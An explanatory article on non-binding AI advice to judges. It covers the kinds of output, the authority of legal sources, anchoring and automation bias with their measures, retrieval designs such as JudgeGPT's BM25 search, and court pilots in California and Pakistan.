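# AI advice to judges on individual cases: how it works, how it can stay non-binding, and whether it anchors their reasoning

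## What non-binding AI advice to a judge is

AI advice to a judge is an AI system's analysis of a particular case that the judge must decide. The judge may use, ignore or reject it. The system, now usually a language model with access to a legal database, reads the file (the claim, the defence and the evidence), looks for relevant statutes, earlier decisions and legal scholarship, and returns anything from a reading list to a fully written judgment. Some courts already use or test such systems. This advice differs from automated adjudication, in which no judge decides the case, and from the older risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court.

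Supporters and critics of AI advice disagree about whether a judge who reads it still decides the case herself. The answer depends a good deal on what the advice contains.

### Six levels of output

Suppose a landlord keeps a former tenant's entire £1,800 deposit because of a scratched wooden floor, and she sues to get it back. Nobody drew up an inventory when she moved in, but she emailed him that week to say the flat was in perfect order. A statute lets landlords deduct the reasonable cost of damage beyond fair wear and tear. In one precedent, the court of appeal held that a landlord without an inventory cannot prove damage and must repay the deposit. In another, a trial court in a different district accepted a tenant's letter in place of an inventory and allowed the deduction. The judge, who also sits in a trial court, could receive any of the following.

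| Level | What the system returns in the deposit case | Outcome suggestion? |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | The statute, the two decisions and a journal article on deposit disputes, with links | No |
| Summary | A page on what the statute requires, what each court decided on which facts, and what the email adds | No |
| Arguments for both sides | For the tenant: no inventory, so no deduction. For the landlord: the email does the inventory's work | No |
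| Predicted outcome | "Tenants recovered the full deposit in seven of ten similar cases" | Yes |
| Recommended outcome | "Order the landlord to repay £1,800", with reasons | Yes |
| Draft ruling | A complete judgment for the tenant, with facts, law, reasoning and order, ready for editing or signature | Yes |

An outcome suggestion is the part of AI advice about how the case should or probably will come out. It can be a prediction about what courts tend to do or a recommendation about what this judge ought to do. A prediction can be accurate even when the courts it describes have been getting the law wrong. A draft ruling goes further than either, since it also supplies the wording and the reasoning.

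The upper and lower rows of the table are slightly less distinct than they look. A summary that omits the trial court's decision contains no suggested outcome, but it still makes the tenant more likely to win.

According to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), the AI in China's "smart courts" already prepares draft decisions in simple cases. It also reviews case files, finds the relevant laws and precedents, and flags procedural errors in judges' own decisions. A human judge still makes the decision.

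### The legal force of the sources

The judge in the deposit case cannot give her four sources equal weight. The statute binds her, and in a common-law system, such as that of England or the United States, so does the decision of a court of appeal above her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes such a precedent as having practical authority, meaning that it is part of the law because the higher court decided it, and a lower court must apply it even when the higher court made a mistake. The judge can still distinguish the precedent by pointing to a difference in the facts (here, the email) and making a narrower ruling, provided that her ruling would still support the result in the earlier case. The trial court's decision from the other district and the journal article are only persuasive authority, which she may follow if it convinces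 her.

In *Authority and Authorities*, Schauer (2008) traces this difference to where a reason gets its force. A substantive reason counts only for someone who believes it, while an authority counts because of its source. His example is the 1916 New York decision *MacPherson v. Buick*, which made manufacturers liable to consumers with whom they had no contract. Lower-court judges in New York then had to follow the new rule even if they thought it was a bad idea. Schauer also questions whether sources divide neatly into binding and persuasive, and looks at which ones a court must use, may use or may not use. Among these, AI advice is at most a source that a court may use.

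Civil-law countries weigh the same materials differently. According to Georgetown Law Library's *German Legal Research Guide*, only the decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court bind lower courts in Germany. Most other decisions bind only the parties, although judges often take them into account. Under Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a court looks first to the statute and then to customary law. If neither gives an answer, the court applies the rule it would make as legislator, following "established doctrine and case law". Doctrine here means the settled views of legal scholars, which an English judge could ignore.

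A summary can leave out all of this. Suppose the system tells the judge, "Courts and commentators accept that written evidence of a flat's condition can replace an inventory." The trial court and the journal article support that sentence, but she could not tell from it that the only decision that binds her supports the opposite view.

The risk is greater when a system searches by similarity of meaning, because a text's wording seldom reveals its legal rank. In *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, de Martim (2026) argues that legal correctness depends on which rule was in force on a given date, where it stood in the hierarchy and which official act gave it that status, and that no measure of similarity between texts can guarantee any of these. The argument is mainly about legislation, though de Martim extends it to case law. Some developers have built rank into their systems. *Legal-R1* (2026),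 a research system for criminal cases, scores precedents by the court's authority as well as by relevance, because similarity alone may return low-authority cases. *LawCompass* (2026) has its language model present higher-ranking sources first, where it has data on rank, and tag every citation as a statute, a case, a web page or an uploaded document. With those tags, the judge could at least see that her "courts and commentators" were one case and one article, and check which court had decided the case.

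### Three senses of "non-binding"

"Non-binding" can mean that the judge has no legal duty to follow the advice, that she faces no practical penalty for departing from it, or that it has no psychological influence on her, so that she reaches the view she would have reached without it. Advice can be non-binding in one of these senses and not in the others.

Ensuring that the judge has no legal duty to follow the advice is the easy part, because a court can do it with one sentence in its rules. In Schauer's terms, the advice then offers her substantive reasons but has no authority, so if she finds its reasoning about the email weak, she can disregard it.

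The practical burden of departing from a recommendation is harder to remove. Signing the draft ruling for the tenant takes a minute, while writing the opposite judgment takes an afternoon. The burden grows if the court requires written reasons for every override (a decision that departs from the recommendation), or if the judge expects the losing party to cite the system's recommendation on appeal.

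Psychological pull is harder still, because the judge may not notice it, and some of it may be justified. German judges often follow decisions that do not bind them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* give two possible explanations for habits of this kind. Courts may be running an unofficial system of precedent, or they may sincerely think that appellate judges are more likely to be right because they have more experience and sit in larger benches. The second would not be a failure of independence. An AI system with a good enough record could earn the same sort of weight, and a judge who moved towards its advice for that reason would be weighing evidence. The concern is that a judge may move towards the advice for reasons unrelated to its quality.

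Hardly anyone proposes that judges should have a legal duty to follow AI advice. Most of the dispute is therefore about how hard it is in practice for a judge to depart from the advice, and how strongly the advice influences the judge's thinking. These are factual questions, so a rule declaring the advice non-binding cannot settle them.

### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring occurs when a figure or conclusion someone has seen pulls their later judgment toward it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them.

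The deposit case shows the difference between automation bias and anchoring. Suppose the system recommends that the landlord keep £1,200 for the floor, on the assumption that it was new, but a receipt in the file shows that it was twelve years old. If the judge has read the receipt and deducts £1,200 anyway, that is automation bias. If she rejects the £1,200 because of the receipt but lowers the deduction only to £800, when she would have settled on £400 without seeing the system's figure, that is anchoring. Anchoring requires neither a machine nor an error, since the sum in the landlord's own claim could have the same effect. Automation bias does not require a number. It also has a less obvious form, the omission error, in which the judge never looks for the receipt because the system's summary doesn't mention it.

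Anchoring and automation bias overlap in practice, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's output as one facet of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured both in the same people. The subjects were 28 pathology experts, not judges, and the advice came from image-analysis software, not a language model. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's estimate visible. Performance improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice, which is automation bias. Anchoring was more widespread. Across all the estimates, the AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did. Time pressure did not make the switches to wrong answers more frequent, but it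 made the resulting errors larger.

The extra work of departing from AI advice and the psychological pull to follow it can also reinforce each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Data labelling is very different from judging, but a judge who rejects AI advice faces a similar kind of extra effort, such as the afternoon it takes to write a contrary ruling.

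### Measuring the pull

When a person gives an estimate, sees advice and then gives a final estimate, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a judge provisionally settles on a sentence of 24 months, reads a recommendation of 36 and imposes 30, she has moved 6 of the 12 months between her first estimate and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she did not move, and 1 means that she adopted the advice in full. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, as someone who distrusts the source may do. The ratio can be misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the system had recommended 25 months and the judge had imposed 26, the weight would be 2, which makes a small adjustment look like extreme deference.

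Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Soll and Larrick (2009) in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study by Pálfi and colleagues (2022) in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way. If the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, moving halfway is generally rational. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a 2026 paper on how people combine advice from several sources, treats the final estimate as an average in which each source is weighted by how precise the person thinks it is. On that model, a judge who gives the advice a weight of *w* regards it as *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) times as precise as her own estimate. A weight of 0.5 means she considers the two equally precise, 0.3 means she considers the advice a little under half as precise, and 0.8 means four times as precise. So the judge's move from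 24 months to 30 doesn't show bias unless the system's advice deserved less weight than her own estimate.

The weight of advice needs a first estimate, and a judge who opens the file and the AI advice together never forms one. For that situation researchers compare groups. They give everyone the same case, show some people a high figure and others a low one, and calculate the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (mean answer under the high anchor − mean answer under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

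If judges who saw a recommendation of 36 months imposed 29 on average, and judges who saw 12 months imposed 20, the index would be 9 ÷ 24, or about 0.38. An index of 0 means the recommendations made no difference, and an index of 1 means the average sentences differed by as much as the recommendations did.

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the index in 1995. They used medians, while this version uses means. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes their procedure. One group of 53 Berkeley students estimated 15 uncertain quantities, and the researchers used the spread of those guesses to set a low and a high anchor for each quantity. Another 103 students first judged whether the true value was above or below an anchor and then gave their own estimate. The average index was 0.49.

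*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) found an average anchoring index of 0.61 among players of a mobile prediction game whose hints were true facts, such as a flight's longest or shortest recent duration. On a further 12 questions, the hint was a made-up prediction from a member of the game's team, and these hints moved players more than the facts did. The players were laypeople guessing at share prices and flight times, so the size of the effect may not carry over to courts. Still, AI advice is more like the team member's prediction than like a bare fact. Some of the influence of the true hints may also have been warranted, and the index cannot separate that part from the rest.

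### How many judges use AI

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. In December 2025 a team led from Northwestern University surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. LawNext, a legal technology news site, gives the margin of error as about nine percentage points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. Some answers were also inconsistent, as the 51% who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" included 15 judges who had just reported using a tool.

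Most of this use is research and summary, at the lower levels of the table. Thirty per cent of the judges used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only 4.5% used it to inform decisions, 1.8% to make them and 1.8% to draft documents for filing, such as orders and opinions. A newer survey, the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), found that about half of the state-court judges and law clerks who responded use AI for legal research. It had only 116 respondents, many of whom were neither judges nor clerks, and the institute, which co-published it, belongs to a company that sells legal AI.

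Judges may also receive AI advice without asking for it. In the federal survey, Jaitley and colleagues found that 39.8% of judges reported that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some judges did not know whether their staff used AI. A clerk's memo on the deposit case could contain an AI system's summary or recommendation without a label identifying it.

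## How a system turns legal sources into advice

The standard way to produce AI advice is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from the passages found. The search gives the model the text of the law and lets the judge see where an answer came from. A well-documented example is JudgeGPT, an assistant for trial judges in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building it with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and testing it in a large experiment, in which districts with more trained users resolved more cases.

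### From a question to an answer with footnotes

JudgeGPT's collection holds 128,292 judicial opinions, the oldest from 1900, and 943 statutes. Before any judge asked a question, the developers split every document into passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or about two pages. Neighbouring passages overlap by 128 tokens, so a sentence at a cut usually appears whole in at least one passage.

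When a judge types a question, the system chooses search terms from it, ranks the passages with a keyword formula called BM25 and takes the top ten. It sends these passages, about 10,000 tokens in all, along with the judge's question to a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The model writes an answer with footnotes, and the judge can open each footnote to read the passage it cites.

The model also receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that judges can neither see nor edit. JudgeGPT's prompt describes the model as a legal assistant to a Pakistani judge, lists research, summaries, drafting and translation among its tasks, and instructs it to "make sure to only cite cases given to you". It does not instruct the model to report contrary decisions or to put binding decisions first. The prompt limits which cases the model may cite, but the model can still draw on what it learned in training,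 so a sentence without a footnote may have no source in the collection.

The same process can produce anything from an explanation of a statute to a full opinion, depending on what the judge types. Mehmood and colleagues classified the judges' prompts and found that in nearly 60%, the judge wanted information about law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the system to assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order without much guidance.

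### How keyword search ranks the law

BM25 gives each passage a score for each search word it contains and adds the scores up. Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, set out the formula:

score = sum over the search words of: weight × [tf × (k₁ + 1)] ÷ [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × l ÷ L)]

weight = log[(N − df + 0.5) ÷ (df + 0.5)]

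- tf is the number of times the search word occurs in the passage.
- N is the number of passages in the collection, and df is the number that contain the word. A rare word therefore has a high weight.
- l is the length of the passage, and L is the average length of all passages.
- k₁ controls how much repetition of a word adds to the score. The usual value is 1.2.
- b controls how far the formula marks down long passages. The usual value is 0.75.

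Suppose the judge in the deposit case searches for "inventory", a word found in about one passage in eight. Its weight is then about 2 (using natural logarithms). In a passage of average length, l ÷ L is 1, so the bracket containing b is also 1, and the score is 2 × (tf × 2.2) ÷ (tf + 1.2). One occurrence scores 2 × 2.2 ÷ 2.2 = 2.0, and three score 2 × 6.6 ÷ 4.2, or about 3.1. However often the word appears, the score stays below 4.4. A word found in only one passage in a thousand has a weight of about 6.9, so one occurrence of it scores higher than any number of occurrences of "inventory".

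Suppose another appeal decision contains the sentence, "A landlord who made no record of the flat's condition at the outset cannot charge the tenant for its condition at the end." This is the principle the judge is looking for, but it scores 0 because the sentence doesn't contain "inventory". A passage about a shop tenant's unsold stock that mentions "inventory" three times scores 3.1 and ranks above it.

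The formula also has no term for the court or the date. JudgeGPT's passages are nearly all the same length, so its ranking depends almost entirely on which words they contain. A 1950 opinion can therefore rank as high as the later decision in which a higher court overruled it.

### Search by meaning

Embeddings are meant to help the system find passages that express a similar meaning in different words. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more, that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes one for the question and one for each passage, then ranks the passages by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the question's. "Made no record of the flat's condition" should then get a list similar to that of "no inventory", although the phrases share only the word "no".

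Search by meaning doesn't always beat keyword search on legal texts. Mori and colleagues tested ten search methods on paragraphs from judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. Each method had to find the earlier paragraphs that a given paragraph cited. BM25, a keyword search method, placed 63.6% of the cited paragraphs in its top five results, against 61.3% for the best embedding model not trained on the court's judgments. A model trained on them beat both. BM25's advantage was clearest where the wording overlapped less, even though the court often repeats its own phrases word for word, which ought to favour keyword search. Mori and colleagues suggest that other material in a paragraph may make matching harder for the embedding models.

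*When Rules Learn* (2026) reports a similar result on a collection of Chinese cases, where BM25 found more of the relevant decisions than three embedding models, two of them trained on legal text. Its system therefore keeps keyword search and has an AI agent add synonyms and legal terms to the query. In the deposit case, the agent might add "schedule of condition" to a search for "inventory". Other developers combine keyword search with embeddings. *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) scores precedents by α × BM25 + (1 − α) × similarity of meaning, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose.

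A failed search can be hard to notice. *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tests built around legal briefs, includes a review of 80 searches in which both BM25 and an embedding model missed the right case. In over 75% of them, both still returned at least one case on the same topic. A judge who gets a list of cases about deposits and inventories has little reason to suspect that the most important one is missing.

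### What newer court tools do differently

JudgeGPT originally used GPT-4. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* points out that GPT-4 predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The researchers have since updated both the model and the database, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026).

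The tools that courts began testing in 2026 also work from more than a typed question. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is trying one made by the American company Learned Hand. Court staff upload the case file, and the system organises the record, does the research and prepares an analysis or draft suited to the type of motion. It links its output to the relevant places in the file and runs several rounds of checks. LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the system combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six Los Angeles judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, although the court says it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided. Attorneys in Riverside County, also in California, use it for research memos but not for rulings.

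Research papers describe in more detail how a system can get from the case file to a draft. In *Enhancing Judgment Document Generation via Agentic Legal Information Collection and Rubric-Guided Optimization* (2026), an AI agent reads the facts, plans several searches, reorders the results and has a language model choose among them. The system then merges the chosen results with those of an ordinary search. *VERDICT* (2026) divides the work among several agents. One extracts the key facts from the file, another uses them to find statutes, a third drafts a decision, and a supervisor can send the draft back for revision.

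For the deposit case, a system of this kind could search separately for the burden of proof, the value of a tenant's own statement and the depreciation of wooden floors. JudgeGPT would have covered all three only if the judge had thought to ask about them, but this kind of system also selects the questions to research.

### How the advice can tilt without suggesting an outcome

Each step in this process can favour the landlord or the tenant, even if the system never suggests who should win.

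The collection itself can tilt the advice. One database, easylaw.ai, supplied 109,456 of JudgeGPT's opinions, or 85%. It was a sensible choice because Pakistani judges commonly use it when they draft judgments, but the advice is likely to miss whatever the database lacks. In the deposit case, a collection limited to appeal decisions would contain the precedent that helps the tenant but not the trial court's ruling for the landlord. Adding every trial decision could have the opposite effect. If forty trial courts had accepted letters in place of inventories, their rulings could take all ten places and push out the one decision that binds the judge.

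Cutting documents into passages can change what they appear to mean. De Martim gives the example of an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that, read alone, only names "religious entities and temples of any cult". The rule that governments may not tax them comes from the article's opening words and an intermediate item. An overlap of 128 tokens between passages preserves a sentence that falls on a cut, but doesn't carry over a condition from three pages earlier. Judgments often set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, so a passage that ends before the rejection can read like the court's own view.

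Ranking precedents requires deciding how much authority should count. *Legal-R1* scores a precedent as α × relevance + (1 − α) × authority. Suppose the appeal decision scores 0.6 for relevance and 1.0 for authority, while the trial decision, whose facts are closer to the deposit case, scores 0.9 and 0.2. With α at 0.5, the appeal decision ranks first, by 0.80 to 0.55. With α at 0.8, the trial decision ranks first, by 0.76 to 0.68. A developer who sets α without knowing the case therefore determines which party's precedent the judge reads first. *Legal-R1* also selects precedents with a range of sentencing outcomes, because the closest matches may all have ended the same way and make an open question look settled.

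Differences in design can greatly change which cases a legal search returns, and therefore which law its user reads. The ABA Journal describes an older comparison in which researchers ran the same search in six legal databases. Only 7% of the cases in the top ten results were returned by all six databases, and 40% of the cases each database returned appeared in no other database's results.

A summary of the facts can tilt the advice further when the system also uses it to search. In *VERDICT*, the system searches for statutes using the extracted facts, not the full file. If a system built this way also searched for precedents, and its summary left out the tenant's email, it would have no reason to look for decisions about written evidence and would probably miss the trial court's ruling. The judge would receive a memo that favoured the tenant on both the facts and the law, though every sentence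 and footnote in it could be accurate.

Summaries of precedents carry a similar risk. In the article that Telkom University republished, one Pakistani judge says they now ask JudgeGPT for "the crux" of a precedent instead of reading ten pages of it. In the deposit case, the crux of the appeal decision is that a landlord without an inventory must repay the deposit. From that alone, the judge hearing the case could not tell whether the earlier tenant had, like the current one, confirmed the flat's condition in writing. If the earlier tenant had not, the judge could distinguish the precedent and rule for the landlord.

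A split in the case law is difficult to describe neutrally. A system could present the same decisions as a rule with an exception ("A landlord needs an inventory, although one trial court has accepted a letter") or as an open question ("Courts disagree about whether a letter can replace an inventory"). Which is fairer depends on whether the appeal court's ruling covers tenants who confirmed the condition of the flat in writing, which is the question the judge has to decide.

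A memo also has to present one side first, and the order affects how the evidence looks. The missing inventory looks like a technicality if the memo opens with the tenant's email, but if the inventory comes first, the email becomes an objection that the landlord has to prove. The effect could be stronger with a draft ruling. A Los Angeles judge quoted by LAist feared that courts would use a tentative ruling on a racial bias petition as a reference point and "then get stuck to that initial analysis".

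A human law clerk makes all of these choices too, but a clerk's habits affect one judge's cases, while a setting in a shared system affects every judge who uses it. A judge can use footnotes to check whether a passage supports a sentence, but not to find cases that the search missed.

### Scholarship

JudgeGPT's collection contains no legal scholarship. German judges would miss it because they use commentaries in their work. A commentary goes through a legal code section by section and collects what courts and scholars have said about each disputed point.

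Prior, Wais and Grabmair (2026), in *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation*, tried to produce legal commentaries from court decisions alone. They started with 4,555 decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice and selected those that cited four important provisions of the Civil Code. A language model summarised how each paragraph applied the provision, and software grouped the summaries by topic. Four models each turned the groups into commentaries. A team member with legal training, who rated the results blind, gave the best model an average of 4.4 out of 5. No model averaged more than 3.75 for whether its citations supported its statements.

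None of the generated commentaries weighed conflicting opinions on a problem of interpretation against each other, although lawyers often consult commentaries for that purpose. Prior and colleagues attribute this to the sources available to their system. Much of the German literature is in commercial databases that the system could not access, so it missed scholars' arguments against the court's position and their proposals for cases that no court has yet decided. In theory, the scholars' arguments carry as much weight in a later German case as the court's own.

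Copyright makes legal sources harder to access. Westlaw, the legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes, or short statements of the points decided, to judgments. ROSS Intelligence used them to train a rival search tool. According to the ABA Journal, the trial judge found that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its defence of fair use. He reasoned that distilling or explaining part of an opinion can be creative. The ruling concerned training a tool that was not generative AI, so it does not settle whether a court's system may retrieve and quote commentary.

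Courts can avoid much of this problem by buying AI tools from companies that already publish commentary. LAist reports that about a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered a records request said they use AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also publish legal treatises. However, the scholarship a judge sees may then depend on which publisher her court pays.

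A system that uses legal scholarship needs a way to tell majority views from minority ones. Counting texts is a poor method, because five commentaries may all repeat the same original article, and a large publisher's authors will outnumber a small one's. De Martim makes the related point that a legal rule can be common in a collection without being valid. An entry would be more useful if it named the supporters of each view, gave their main argument and stated whether any court has adopted it. For the deposit case, it might read, "One author argues that a tenant's written description should replace an inventory. A trial court has accepted this, and no appeal court has ruled on it."

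Summarizing can easily erase those distinctions. Suppose the journal article says, "Courts should treat a tenant's own description of the flat as equivalent to an inventory." A summary that drops "courts should treat" turns the author's proposal into a statement of law: "A tenant's own description of the flat is equivalent to an inventory." The footnote would still lead to a real article on the right subject. In Switzerland, the mistake could also change the sentence's legal weight, because the Civil Code directs judges to established doctrine when they fill a gap in the law, and one author's proposal is not established doctrine.

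Practitioners expect a commentary to say which interpretation is better, so strict neutrality would not solve the problem. Prior and colleagues ask whose values a system should apply when it makes that judgment. They worry that a seemingly objective machine could revive the old belief that every legal question has one right answer that technology can find.

### Predicting a decision and arguing for one

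Predicting an outcome is different from arguing for one. A forecasting system learns from past decisions, and researchers usually test it by checking how often its predictions match the actual results. A legal argument applies the statute and the binding precedents to the facts. The two methods usually lead to the same answer, because courts usually apply the law correctly.

When a debtor never responds to a claim, a court can give the creditor a default judgment, but only if the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt-collection cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted one. In 4% of them, defects in the papers should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10%, the court should have awarded less because of inconsistencies.

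Suppose a forecasting system had learned from this record and predicted "granted" in all 188 cases. It would have matched the court every time, because the audit covered only successful applications. In seven or eight of those cases the correct legal answer would have been no, but predicting "granted" in them would count as a correct forecast in any sample.

The assistant described in the same paper checks the filings against each statutory requirement rather than forecasting the outcome. Its developers designed it with attorneys and judges from the court, and it supports its recommendations with quotations and tables from the filings. A judge can therefore check a recommendation against the file and reject it if the quoted page does not support it, which she could not do with a forecast such as "granted, 95% likely."

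Forecasts also lag behind changes in the law. Before *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916, a system trained on New York decisions would have predicted that consumers usually lose when they sue a manufacturer they have no contract with. The day after the decision, almost all of its training data would still have supported that answer, while a lawyer who had read the new case could have argued for the right one. A client deciding whether to settle may need the forecast more than the argument, but a judge needs the argument, because what courts usually do is not a legal reason unless the law gives those courts' decisions weight.

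The earliest legal AI was mostly built for argument. In the 1980s, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues translated much of the British Nationality Act into logical rules, so that a program could work out whether someone was a citizen and list the rules it had used. Such programs became known as expert systems. In the same decade, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, which used case-based reasoning for American trade-secret disputes. It compared a new dispute with earlier ones on legally important features, cited the best precedent for one side, distinguished it for the other, then offered a reply. People had to encode the rules and cases by hand, which kept these systems small, but a user could trace every step.

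Language models can work with far more law, but they make it hard to tell a forecast from an argument. "The court is likely to order repayment of the deposit" could mean that tenants usually win, that the statute and the precedent require it, or only that such sentences often follow such facts in the model's training text. The judge should treat these very differently, but she can't tell from the wording which one applies.

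## The case for giving judges AI analysis

Supporters of AI advice only need to show that courts do better with it than without it, even if it is sometimes wrong. In courts today, a tenant may wait a year to get her deposit back, and the result may depend on which judge hears her case. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet*, Lat compares AI and human judges from a litigant's point of view. He concedes that an AI judge might treat him unfairly, but points out that human judges have biases and blind spots too. Lat is discussing AI that decides cases itself, with a right of appeal to a human. The argument should be easier to make for advice that a judge can reject.

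### Backlogs and hiring

A legal right is worth little to someone who has to wait years to enforce it. Courts receive more cases than their judges can decide promptly, and supporters of AI advice argue that courts cannot hire fast enough to catch up. If the advice lets a judge decide more cases without deciding them less well, a court that refuses it harms the people still waiting.

National Law Review's *AI for Judges Is Both Inevitable and a Good Thing, Done Correctly* (2025) says American courts receive 66 million filings a year. The article appeared after two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained misnamed parties and fabricated quotations, and it attributes those errors to overwork. It argues that a ban will not work because judges who are short of time will use consumer chatbots anyway, and that requiring them to check every citation only adds to their workload. It therefore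 favors better tools, built for courts and grounded in controlling law. It also says delay is partly why Americans' confidence in their courts fell from 59% in 2020 to 35%, but offers no evidence that delay was a cause.

The claim about hiring comes from Shlomo Klapper, a former law clerk at a federal appeals court who founded Learned Hand, the company behind the tool on trial in Los Angeles. In an article republished by LAist, he said courts could perhaps hire more people, but not fast enough for the "exponential increase that's coming". His solution is "to give every single judge and staff attorney their own AI clerk". He has a product to sell, but there is a reason to expect more cases. In an interview, *Learned Hand's Shlomo Klapper on Why Courts Are the Next Frontier* (Ambrogi, 2026), he discusses the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines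 increased the use of coal. Similarly, if a chatbot can write a tenant's claim in five minutes, more tenants will sue.

The same paradox could apply to the courts' own tools. A court that decides deposit claims in a month will attract claims from people who would not have filed when it took a year, so the backlog may return. Supporters can reply that more people would still get their cases decided, which was the aim.

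The time-saving argument supports some kinds of AI advice better than others. In *Judges On AI*, Albright, a federal trial judge in Texas, sees a use for AI in administrative work and in organising material for hearings and opinions, which would leave judges more time for contested issues. This supports giving the judge in the deposit case a summary of the file and the law. It is a much weaker reason to suggest an outcome, because the time saved is meant to let her weigh the email against the missing inventory herself.

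### The California pilots

Besides doing research and drafting, Learned Hand's tool flags misleading statements by lawyers. According to Ambrogi, the Michigan Supreme Court and trial courts in ten states use it. The two California pilots, which began in early 2026, are the best documented.

The Los Angeles court's contract for the tool is worth about $314,000. The six judges in the pilot hear civil cases, and the tool helps them draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that California judges often issue before a hearing. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) adds that the software can condense hundreds of pages of filings and work from samples of a judge's own writing. The court plans to evaluate the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, such as accurate research and neutral writing.

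Riverside County's agreement is worth $10,000. Seven civil and probate attorneys use the tool, mainly for research memos. The court's chief executive told the reporters that the court has no set criteria for expanding the pilot because it is still asking whether the tool helps staff at all.

LAist also describes emails that show how the backlog argument can lead a court to consider a tool for graver cases. Klapper suggested that Riverside list the motions and workflows "that generate the most pain". A court executive named disputes over the exchange of evidence and over attorneys' fees. For criminal cases, the court suggested matters with the largest paper records, such as death penalty habeas petitions, in which prisoners challenge their convictions or sentences. Those files take longest to read, so summarising them saves the most time, but an omission from the summary could also do the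 most harm in these cases. The Los Angeles contract likewise includes plans for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate cases, though the court says it will not extend the tool until its leadership is comfortable.

The Los Angeles court says its tests on decided motions are separate from live cases and that it is "several months, if not years" from implementing such a tool. But its contract allows testing on live cases. Neither court would say whether litigants know about the testing, and their policies require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document.

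Testing the tool on motions that judges have already decided is a sensible way to start. The court can compare the tool's analysis with the judge's ruling without putting any litigant at risk. But such a test cannot show whether the tool would have changed the ruling, since the ruling already exists, and it provides little evidence of how much time the tool would save on a new case. Neither court appears to have published results.

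### The trial in Pakistan

Much better evidence on speed comes from working judges in Pakistan. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. It has 2.26 million pending cases, most of them in the trial courts. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total, to three groups. All the judges had volunteered for an official training programme.

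| Group | Judges | Start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Access to JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | 487 in March 2024, 492 in September 2024, 218 in February 2025 |
| Access to JudgeGPT with generic training | 180 | February 2025 |
| Generic training without access | 182 | February 2025 |

The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered legal technology more broadly. Judges without access also took the generic course, so attending lectures and dealing with instructors could not explain a difference between the groups. The first group is so large because Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy wanted more judges to receive the full package.

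Mehmood and colleagues estimate that targeted training increased judges' use of AI fourfold overall. By the fortieth week, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50. A court that provides access without training is therefore unlikely to see much use.

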